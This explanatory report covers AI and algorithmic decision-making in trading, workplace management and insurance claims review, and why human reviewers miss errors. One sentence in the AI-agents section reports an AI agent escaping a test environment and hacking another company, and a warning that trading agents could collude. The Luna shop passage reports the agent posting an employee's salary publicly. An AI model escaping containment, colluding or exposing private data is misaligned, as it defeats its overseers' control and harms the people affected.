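$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{affected}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}.$$

Suppose the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) widened by 5 cents for the affected shares and by 3 cents for the others. The estimated effect of closing the floor would be 2 cents. Subtracting the 3 cents matters because the pandemic was making almost every share more expensive to trade that month.

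Spreads and pricing errors rose for the affected shares relative to the comparison shares. The floor later partially reopened in two stages with different arrangements, which let the economists study why the floor mattered. They concluded that meeting in person probably helps traders pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

The floor closed during a panic, when floor traders' information may be unusually valuable, so the effect could be smaller in a calm month. Shares with floor traders might also have reacted differently to the pandemic for other reasons, although the partial reopenings make that less of a concern. The result resembles those for the car parts merchants and trade creditors, who improved on a model when they had information that wasn't in it. These findings don't support having people approve each order, since the floor traders contributed information rather than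 approval.

### AI agents and the emergency stop

An execution algorithm follows a narrow instruction, such as selling a given set of shares by the market close. An AI agent could read the news, form a strategy, place the orders and revise its plan, so it could also take over the choice of what to hold.

In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that, for now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. According to the Bank's assessment, published in April, this is because firms found advanced AI too hard to interpret and predict, and judged that the risks exceeded the gains in their most important activities. The Bank warned that this could change quickly as the technology improves. It also noted that a firm deciding whether to deploy an agent has little reason to consider how sharper price swings would harm others.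 It asked its staff and the FCA to study agents in payments and financial markets.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators, proposed safeguards in June. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists 12 non-binding practices for firms to choose from. TechCentral (2026) reported that the proposals include limits on what agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain value. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at scale shaped the oversight proposals.

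Requiring approval above a threshold is a sensible compromise, but Citigroup's experience suggests it could fail in two ways. A threshold on each order misses orders that are dangerous only in total. Citigroup's $2 billion limit let through 291 orders worth $196 billion altogether. The person who gets the request may also just click "OK". The threshold would need to cover everything an agent is trying to do, and the request would need to give the reviewer a reason to question the order, for example by comparing it with the client's original instruction.

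The final version, published in October, calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's behaviour can change when it gets new tools or prompts. An agent may therefore come to behave differently from how it did when the firm approved it.

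Breeden doubts that keeping a human in the loop for every action an AI agent takes is realistic. The Bank of England is working with the BIS and Germany's central bank on simulated markets to learn which design features lead many agents to trade the same way. Breeden suggested that this work could also explore a "kill switch" that would limit or halt trading across a market if faulty AI caused a collapse. By September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for a kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

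The flash crash offers some support for stopping a whole market at once. The futures exchange's five-second halt applied to everyone and prices steadied afterwards, whereas the separate pauses at individual firms removed buyers while sellers carried on. But a longer halt would prevent investors who urgently need to sell from doing so. Someone would also have to decide when trading could safely restart, which could be difficult, given that Knight's staff could not work out what was wrong with their own eight servers in 45 minutes.

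The Bank of England gave further warnings in November. Jonathan Hall, one of its policymakers, cautioned that trading agents could collude as well as amplify price swings (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Bank's assessment that month considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). These concerns are about the future. In a survey mentioned in HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*, 86% of financial firms were using AI but did not yet consider it critical to their business.

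*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders do not expect agents to be able to replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but the NYSE study gives some support to the point about relationships, and agents have already misbehaved outside finance. CNA reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company. The traders' timescale is more doubtful. Firms are holding back because they currently think the risks outweigh the gains, and a firm may change its mind if it sees a competitor profit from trading agents.

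## Management: schedules, ratings and dismissals

Managers judge the same workers every day, whereas lenders judge most borrowers once, when they apply. Managers do this mostly through small decisions about who does which job, how fast and how well. A firm can automate some of these decisions and leave the rest to a supervisor, so working out how much of a manager's job software now does means looking at each type of decision separately.

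| Task | What goes in | What the software produces | Whether a manager must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating work | Expected demand, staff availability, location | A rota, or an offer of a single job | Usually for a rota, but not when an app offers jobs directly |
| Instructing | Orders, stock locations, past sales | The next item to fetch, a route, a customer to call | No, the instruction goes straight to the worker |
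| Monitoring | Scans, log-ins, GPS, keystrokes, recorded calls | A running record, sometimes with alerts | Only when an alert arrives |
| Evaluating | The record, targets, customer ratings | A score, a ranking or a draft review | Usually in an office, often not on a platform |
| Rewarding | Scores, sales, hours worked | A proposed pay rise, a bonus or better access to jobs | Usually for a pay rise, often not for a bonus that follows a formula |
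| Sanctioning | Low scores, absences, complaints | A warning, fewer job offers or a less visible profile | Depends on the employer |
| Dismissing | Past warnings, or a rating below a cut-off | A recommendation, or a closed account | Usually in a conventional firm, sometimes not on a platform |

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) sorts the algorithms employers use to manage workers into three groups, following the economist Richard Edwards's 1979 account of workplace control. Employers use the first group to direct workers, by restricting what they can see or do and recommending actions. They use the second to evaluate workers, by recording and rating what they do, and the third to discipline workers, by rewarding some and replacing others.

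Recommendations can be very useful. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, analysed its messages and found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict that someone needed emergency help, a link few supervisors would have thought of. Moving such messages up the queue cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39.

Restrictions are harder for a worker to notice. Uber's app did not show drivers a passenger's destination until they had accepted the ride, so drivers could refuse a ride but lacked the information to judge whether they should.

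Ratings often depend heavily on human judgement, but the judgement is that of customers. A supervisor who marks a worker down unfairly may have to justify it to the worker or to her own boss, but a passenger who gives one star does not. Kellogg and colleagues cite evidence that customers discriminate in online labour markets. In these cases the software only averages the scores, and hundreds of unaccountable customers have replaced one accountable supervisor.

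### From a low score to a dismissal

In a large warehouse described by Kellogg and colleagues, handheld scanners recorded details such as lateness and time spent searching a bin that did not contain the right item. A program turned these into a score for each worker. When someone's score was consistently lower than expected, the program alerted a manager, who was supposed to redirect the worker. The manager still had to act, but the program determined which workers were singled out.

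An employer can also automate warnings and dismissals. In 2019 The Verge published documents from a labour dispute at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In them, Amazon's lawyer wrote that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. The warehouse had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in just over a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the process, but any dismissal they did not review was still automated.

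The rule that converts scores into warnings can matter more than the accuracy of the scores. Suppose a warehouse expects 100 items an hour, issues a warning for any week below that, and dismisses anyone who gets three warnings in 12 weeks. A worker averages 104 items an hour, but her weekly figure varies with a standard deviation of 5, because some weeks bring heavier items or more jams on the conveyor. If her weekly figures follow a normal distribution, she falls below 100 in about 21% of weeks. If the weeks are also independent, her chance of at least three warnings is

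$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{12}{k}(0.21)^k(0.79)^{12-k}\approx 0.48.$$

So the warehouse would dismiss nearly half of the workers like her within three months, although they beat the target on average. If it compared her 12-week average with the target instead, she would have about a 0.3% chance of falling short. A supervisor who had to approve the dismissal might not catch the problem, because the file would correctly show three weeks in which she missed the target.

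Workers on a ride-hailing or delivery platform may have no supervisor to ask. Kellogg and colleagues report that platforms could remove workers automatically when their ratings fell below a set level, and that Uber drivers with low ratings and acceptance rates faced immediate deactivation (closure of their accounts). If the cut-off were an average of 4.6 over the last 100 ratings, a driver whose other ratings were all five stars would fall below it with eleven one-star ratings. Those ratings would count even if the passengers were angry about the fare, which the driver doesn't set.

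Automated dismissals can go wrong, as at Amazon Flex, where self-employed drivers deliver parcels in their own cars. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Stephen Normandin, a driver in Phoenix, lost his work through an automated email after almost four years. He said the system had penalised him for problems he could not control, such as locked apartment complexes. A supervisor could have checked this in a few minutes by phoning him.

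Some sanctions resemble dismissal but are not called that. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, hid the profiles of people who had not worked for 30 days, so clients could not find them. A freelancer with a hidden profile still has an account and may not realise why work has stopped coming in. Upwork also closed the accounts of some freelancers who kept bidding for projects without winning any.

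*Algorithms at Work* uses research on platforms and warehouses from before 2020, and firms may have changed particular rules since. Since then, Dutch courts have ruled on drivers' dismissals, and the EU's Platform Work Directive has required that a person decide whether to close a worker's account.

### Platforms and conventional firms

Platforms are the clearest case of software displacing managers because the same software often offers the work, sets the pay, collects the ratings and dismisses workers. A conventional employer usually buys separate tools for some of these tasks and keeps a manager who can consider their results together. The manager may know that a slow week followed a bereavement, or that a complaint came from a customer who complains about everyone.

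Kellogg and colleagues argue that older bureaucracies were rigid but usually let workers appeal to a person who could make an exception. Full automation removes that person. On some platforms, workers lost accounts and wages without explanation or a way to appeal.

But software doesn't have to work this way. One study they cite compared three platforms offering similar small online tasks. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers competed freely for each task and had to be constantly on call. CloudFactory organised the work more like an assembly line, which reduced competition and gave workers more choice over their hours. Since the tasks were similar, the difference came from how each company set up its platform.

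A human manager doesn't guarantee a fair hearing either. Other research in the review found that employers who settled disputes through personal relationships sometimes followed due process less closely than those who used algorithmic systems. Some Uber drivers also felt the app gave them autonomy, because they could make choices at each stage of the work. A driver who has left a job under a bad supervisor may reasonably prefer the app, though she may change her mind if it closes her account by mistake.

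### How common these tools are

The best international figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). It asked about 15 ways of using software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, and counted any firm that used at least one as an adopter.

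| Share of managers whose firm has | United States | Average of France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Tools for instructing | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Tools for monitoring | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools for evaluating | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

These figures are high partly because, as the OECD notes, its definition is broad. It covers software that collects data about workers without analysing it, and tools that don't use AI. A firm could count as an adopter if it used an electronic time clock or a program that fills in the weekly rota. But the broad definition can't explain why more than three quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools.

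Firms were more cautious about tools with serious consequences for workers. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had software for sanctioning poor performance, compared with 23% for rewarding good performance. The survey had no separate category for dismissal, so the 14% could include anything from an automatic reminder about lateness to a recommendation to fire someone.

Sixty percent of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions. They reported having more information, deciding faster and having more autonomy, which suggests that the software mostly supports decisions in their firms. But they were judging their own work, and the managers who overruled the job test in Hoffman and colleagues' study presumably also thought they were choosing well. The survey also has a selection problem, because companies that have replaced their mid-level managers with an app have few left to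 survey.

Nearly two thirds of managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions. Managers also mentioned being unable to follow the software's logic (27%) and inadequate protection of workers' health (27%). American managers were the most likely to report concerns, but they also commonly believed the tools reduced bias. Managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to think the tools had no effect on bias or made it worse.

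Surveys of workers measure the share of workers who report being monitored, not the share of firms that monitor. In a firm of 1,000 people that records calls only in its 200-person call centre, a manager would report that the firm monitors workers, but only 20% of the workers would report being monitored. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues surveyed workers across the EU for the European Commission in 2025, and a little over a third said that their employer digitally monitored their working hours. This is compatible with the finding that 67% of European managers worked at firms with some monitoring tool.

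Workers' representatives were less positive than the managers about the tools. In *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD called the adoption rates alarming and the protections inadequate. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. The OECD says more research is needed on whether these safeguards work, which is reasonable because guidelines alone are enough for a firm to be counted.

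### How workers and managers get round the software

Workers don't always do what the software recommends. *Algorithms at Work* describes a telecommunications company where a model recommended which customers salespeople should target but gave no reasons. The salespeople worked on commission, and the recommendations often conflicted with their own judgement, so they only pretended to follow them. The company eventually fired many of the salespeople. They may have known their customers better than the model did, or they may have been as overconfident as the car parts merchants, but the company could not easily tell which from its records because the salespeople had hidden what they were really doing.

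Resistance can also lead to closer monitoring. When security staff at American airports tried to stay out of their managers' sight, the managers increased surveillance, which gave the staff more reason to hide.

Managers can also soften a system's effects on employees. At a digital marketing agency, the software's evaluations stayed the same, but managers decided how to act on them and talked through the results with employees instead of just passing on the numbers. These conversations reduced stress and helped employees learn.

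Sometimes people can't work round the software because they no longer know how to do the job without it. Amazon's warehouses used an algorithm to store goods wherever there was space, without keeping similar items together. When the algorithm broke down, workers had no way of finding anything, and neither would a supervisor with full permission to take over.

### Chatbots for reviews, pay and layoffs

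A manager can now automate part of her job without a specialised system. She can paste an employee's results into a chatbot and ask for a performance review, and her employer may not know she has done so.

Most of the figures on managers' use of AI in personnel decisions come from companies with something to sell. Resume Builder, a CV-writing website, commissioned a June 2025 poll of 1,342 American managers and reported it in *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*. About 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those, or 61% of all those polled, used it for decisions about the people who reported to them. Of that 61%, 77% used AI to determine promotions and 64% to determine terminations, which is 47% and 39% of all the managers polled. The "half" in the title is therefore about right for promotions but too high for firing.

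Among managers in the poll who used AI to manage people, 5% let it make decisions without human input all the time and 16% did so often. Together they made up about 13% of all managers polled. These decisions could have been about training materials or development plans, for which 97% and 94% of the same managers used AI, so the figure is less alarming than it would be if it referred to dismissals. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) similarly points out that a manager could be organising data for a review or asking ChatGPT whom to fire. The poll also excluded managers with less than an associate degree or a household income under $75,000, so it probably missed many supervisors in shops and warehouses.

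More recent polls do not settle how widely managers use AI to assess staff. A poll of 1,000 managers for Headway found that 33% had used AI for feedback or reviews, down from 41% in a similar survey a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?* Resume Builder's figures imply that 56% of all managers used it to assess performance. HiBob, which sells personnel software, reported in November that AI was informing pay rises in 50% of cases or firms, but it is unclear which from The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026). "Informing" a pay rise could mean only that someone used AI to look up the going rate for the job.

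IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'* gives an anecdotal example of heavy reliance. A lawyer at a legal technology start-up said her manager hired and fired people based solely on his conversations with ChatGPT, which staff discovered because they shared his account. She was anonymous and had left the company, so her story may be one-sided. If she is right, the decisions would have looked to an outsider like the manager's own.

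### The Meta layoffs

A lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook, involves the same uncertainty. In May 2026 the company announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. In July, 26 of them sued, alleging that Meta had used AI systems to choose whom to dismiss and that the systems had disadvantaged people who took medical or family leave. Meta replied that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI" (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*).

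In their complaint, the plaintiffs say that Meta used several tools to score and rank employees. The tools they name include an internal language model assistant called Metamate, a "second brain" that tracked communications and documents, and a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta used AI to target workers with medical conditions for layoffs* (2026). The plaintiffs also say that Meta considered how much employees used AI, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

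Such scores could penalise leave without anyone intending it. If two engineers produce the same amount in every week they work, but one takes 16 weeks of parental leave, her total for the year is 36/52, or 69%, of her colleague's. Dividing by weeks worked would remove the gap. A manager who knew about the leave might also correct for it, provided that she looked at more than the ranking. The plaintiffs allege that Meta made neither correction.

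Both sides' descriptions could be accurate. If managers picked names from a list that software had ranked, people made the decisions, but the scores strongly influenced who lost their job. The plaintiffs have not proved that this happened, and Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is the hard part* (2026) identifies proof as the main difficulty. Meta holds the records, and its contracts send individual disputes to private arbitration.

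On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to pause the layoffs for the whole group, because lost pay and benefits could be restored later. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true, and said he might reconsider if he received more evidence on "whether and how AI was used", according to Outlook Business' *Meta To Proceed With Layoffs Despite AI Bias Claims*. But because losing legal status could do irreversible harm, he ordered Meta to explain why it had selected four employees who held work visas, as Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs* reports. The order did not cover the other 22 employees, who had made the same allegation about the software.

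### A shop with an AI manager

The fullest public trial of an AI agent as a manager is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened on 1 April 2026. Andon Labs, the start-up behind it, gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs, interviewed about 20 people and hired three. The lab formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, and its staff can intervene, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

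In August the lab announced that Luna had dismissed one of the workers, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People were closely involved in the dismissal, though many headlines called it the first time an AI had fired someone. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. The lab's staff prompted the agent to look for existing policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning, and suggested "parting ways" only after staff asked it to think more carefully about the worker's suitability. Staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

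The agent's role was decision support, and its advice was not very independent. The people at the lab had noticed the problem, raised the question and asked again after the agent proposed only a warning. An agent may well take a second question like that as a hint to be harsher.

Luna was usually a lenient boss. It approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop with no staff and it had to close. When an employee who had warned of a half-hour delay arrived 91 minutes late in July, Luna recorded "no issue". In Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, one worker called it the most lenient boss she had ever had, but said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things. Another said in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* that it was the easiest job he had ever had. But Luna also messaged staff late at night and posted one employee's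 salary in a public channel. By August the shop had lost $62,000.

Reports conflict on whether the dismissed worker had fair warning. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna issued repeated warnings. Entrepreneur, summarising the New York Times, reports that staff were late 27 times in all and that Luna's only response was some version of "no worries". If the second account is right, the worker had good reason to think lateness was acceptable, and a human manager who behaved this way would struggle to defend the dismissal.

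Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, thinks a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner, and he sees no sign in the trial that AI managers are more ruthless. That is fair for this shop, but it has only three employees, and researchers at the lab read the messages. Luna was also lenient partly because it forgot its own rules, so a manager with a better memory might be stricter. A spreadsheet would have been more reliable than Luna for the narrow task of noticing that someone had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The lab replayed the dismissal on seven leading models, which is a sensible way to check how much depends on the model, but a replay can't test how real employees would respond to each one over several months.

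## Why human reviewers miss errors

Firms often answer worries about automated decisions by saying that a person checks them. That person may miss an error for at least four reasons. She may have too little time for each case, or try less hard because the system is usually right. She may not have the information that would expose the error. Or she may suspect an error and let it through because she would be worse off for disagreeing. A firm has to work out which reasons apply, since extra time won't help a reviewer if the relevant document isn't in the file.

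### Too little time per case

The best-documented example of hurried review is at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna built a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is among the conditions for which the company accepts the treatment. If it isn't, the system flags the claim and a company doctor signs off on the refusal. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

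At 1.2 seconds a claim, all 300,000 of Cigna's refusals would take about 100 hours. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. At five minutes a claim, she would have needed about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. A former Cigna doctor described refusing 50 claims in 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each.

Refusing these claims made financial sense for Cigna only if its doctors spent almost no time on them. According to former executives, an individually reviewed refusal can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying a small claim was cheaper than examining it. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim.

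Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by its customers, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that PxDx speeds up approvals and that doctors check the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they agree to a refusal.

The customers' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to make the decision, even if a medical director "pushes the button".

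The 1.2 seconds was the customers' allegation, which the judge had to assume was true at that stage, so the ruling did not establish how long the doctors spent. Drozd also found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the lead plaintiff, and he dismissed the customers' legal claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed March 2027 as the end of arguments over whether the case can cover other customers. The existing schedule puts the trial in November 2027.

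Too many warnings can have the same effect as too many cases, as they did for the Citigroup trader who clicked through 711 alerts.

### Less effort as the system improves

A reviewer with plenty of time may still not use it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who decides whether to read each application closely or follow the system's score.

Suppose half of all applicants are suitable, and the system gives each a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Its precision is $a$. Suitable applicants' scores have the density $a s^{a-1}$, and unsuitable applicants' scores have the density $a(1-s)^{a-1}$. When $a = 1$, both groups' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the score reveals nothing. As $a$ rises, suitable applicants bunch near 1 and unsuitable ones near 0. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an applicant with score $s$ is suitable is

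$$P(\text{suitable}\mid s)=\frac{s^{a-1}}{s^{a-1}+(1-s)^{a-1}}.$$

In the model, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and the effort of close reading reduces her payoff by $C$. Close reading always gives the right answer, so she does it only when her chance of being wrong without it is greater than $C$. If $C$ is 0.2, she reads closely when the applicant's chance of being suitable is between 20% and 80%.

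When $a = 2$, an applicant's chance of being suitable equals their score. The reviewer reads the applications of everyone who scores between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 60% of applicants. She follows the score for the other 40% and misjudges a tenth of them, so her overall error rate is 4%.

The table gives the results for four levels of precision. The last column gives the results if close reading instead produces the wrong answer 10% of the time.

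| Precision $a$ | Errors by the system alone | Files read closely | Errors by the two together | Errors if close reading is 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6% | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Replacing a useless system with a moderately good one raises the error rate from 0% to 4%, because the recruiter stops reading 40% of the files. Further improvements eventually lower the error rate, but never back to zero.

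This result depends heavily on the assumption that close reading is always right, because no system can improve on a perfect reader. If close reading is wrong 10% of the time, a system with a precision of 2 still increases errors, but one with a precision of 5 cuts them from 10% to 2.1%. The recruiter also reads fewer files when close reading is fallible, because reading is less useful to her. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption is a simplification but argues that the tension between accuracy and effort would remain without it.

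The recruiter in the model isn't careless. If her effort is counted along with her errors, the total falls with every improvement in precision, from 0.20 at a precision of 1 to 0.16, 0.09 and 0.02. An employer who pays for her time might reasonably accept a few more errors in return for so much less reading, but the applicants she misjudges don't benefit from the time saved.

### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

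Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelance platform at their usual rates with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job that needed strong mathematics, and judged only the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested this ability, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

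Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no tool or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted. The results leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
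| How often recruiters followed the tool | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect tools were less accurate, but the evidence is weak. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.52$). On a 10-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence, those with the worse tool scored about 7.4 and those with the better one about 7.2. This difference is clearer, but still only borderline significant ($p$ between 0.05 and 0.06).

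The evidence on effort is stronger, since recruiters with the worse tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application. But recruiters with the 85% tool took about as long as those with no tool. The worse tool therefore seems to have made people more careful, perhaps because they had to work out when to trust it, while the better tool did not make them noticeably less attentive than usual.

The economist Jason Collins makes a more basic objection in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). The better tool was right 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time. For every 100 recommendations, their overrides must have introduced about 11 more errors than they corrected. The recruiters would have done better if they had paid no attention and accepted every recommendation. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

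Collins also doubts that the result would replicate, because the instructions for the two tools differed in several small ways. Dell'Acqua told one group that the tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these differences in wording, or the accuracy figures, might have affected the recruiters.

Collins is right about this task, but real recruiters usually have to consider more than one measurable skill and may have information about a job that a tool lacks. The experiment is good evidence that people change how carefully they work in response to a tool's reputation, but it gives an employer little reason to buy a worse tool on purpose.

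### Missing information

More time and effort don't help a reviewer who lacks the information needed to spot the system's error. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they saw no patient records for PxDx claims, and that the claims sent for refusal lacked even the patient's gender. A doctor could have spent an hour on such a claim without learning whether the patient needed the treatment.

Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had taken because his physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. PxDx may have applied its list correctly to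 the codes on the claim, but only someone who had the medical record and was free to look beyond the list could see the error.

Reviewers may also have trouble telling good recommendations from bad ones. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people made predictions with help from an algorithm or another participant. Two thirds preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate person, and the share rose by 7 percentage points when they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. But participants were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations than the better ones, and the chance to intervene made the final decisions less accurate.

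Reviewers can catch more errors when they have information beyond the system's output. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes research on staff who screened calls to an American child welfare hotline. They were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when it displayed an incorrect risk score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. These workers had their own information about the case, whereas Cigna's doctors had little except the codes.

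Reviewers also need to find out how their past decisions turned out. Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal. A doctor who wrongly refused 100 claims would hear about roughly five, if the appeals reached her at all. She might reasonably conclude that the system was working well.

### The personal cost of disagreeing

A reviewer with enough time and information may suspect that the system is wrong and still accept its output. Accepting it can be safer for her even when it is worse for the applicant.

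Suppose she thinks there is a probability $p$ that the system is wrong. If she overrides it and it was right, she gets an amount of blame $B$. If she accepts its output and it was wrong, she gets blame $b$. An override also costs her $k$ in paperwork and awkward conversations. She is better off overriding only if

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,B + k, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{B+k}{B+b}.$$

If both mistakes bring equal blame and an override takes no extra work, the reviewer overrides when the system is more likely wrong than right, which is also when an override improves accuracy. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame as wrongly accepting the system's decision ($B = 4$ and $b = 1$), she overrides only when she is at least 80% sure the system is wrong. If an override also requires paperwork that she dislikes as much as 0.5 units of blame, the threshold rises to 90%, so she accepts a decision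 that she thinks has an 85% chance of being wrong.

Reviewers often risk more blame for a mistaken override than for accepting a system's error. The override is clearly the reviewer's own decision, whereas she can attribute an accepted error partly to the system, the vendor or whoever bought it. Managers can make this worse by discouraging overrides, as they did in Poland's employment service. Cigna sent each of its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished slow doctors, but a doctor who opened every file would have stood out.

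*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission, reports on interviews with 13 volunteers from a larger experiment with personnel and banking staff. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

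Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is, and neither the interviews nor the Cigna records separate the effect of blame from the effects of workload or missing information. The evidence for this cause is therefore weaker than the evidence that people had too little time or information. The hotline workers are also a counterexample, because they departed from wrong scores despite the extra step.

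### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

All four causes can lead to automation bias, where reviewers accept too much of a tool's advice. But researchers also repeatedly find algorithm aversion, where people reject good advice. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the perfect tool still wrongly went against it about 15% of the time.

Gaudeul and colleagues found both tendencies in an experiment. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They then asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals to choose one person from each of 12 pairs as an employee or borrower, and paid the professionals according to how well the people they chose had performed.

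Of the professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that took both into account. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers explained the difference and warned those given the generic AI that relying on its advice might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, so the warning apparently had little effect. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when one candidate's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation, and on average the groups with AI advice earned no more than the group without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

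But the generic AI still changed whom people chose. Without advice, the professionals slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. So the professionals ignored much of the useful advice and still adopted some of the generic AI's discrimination.

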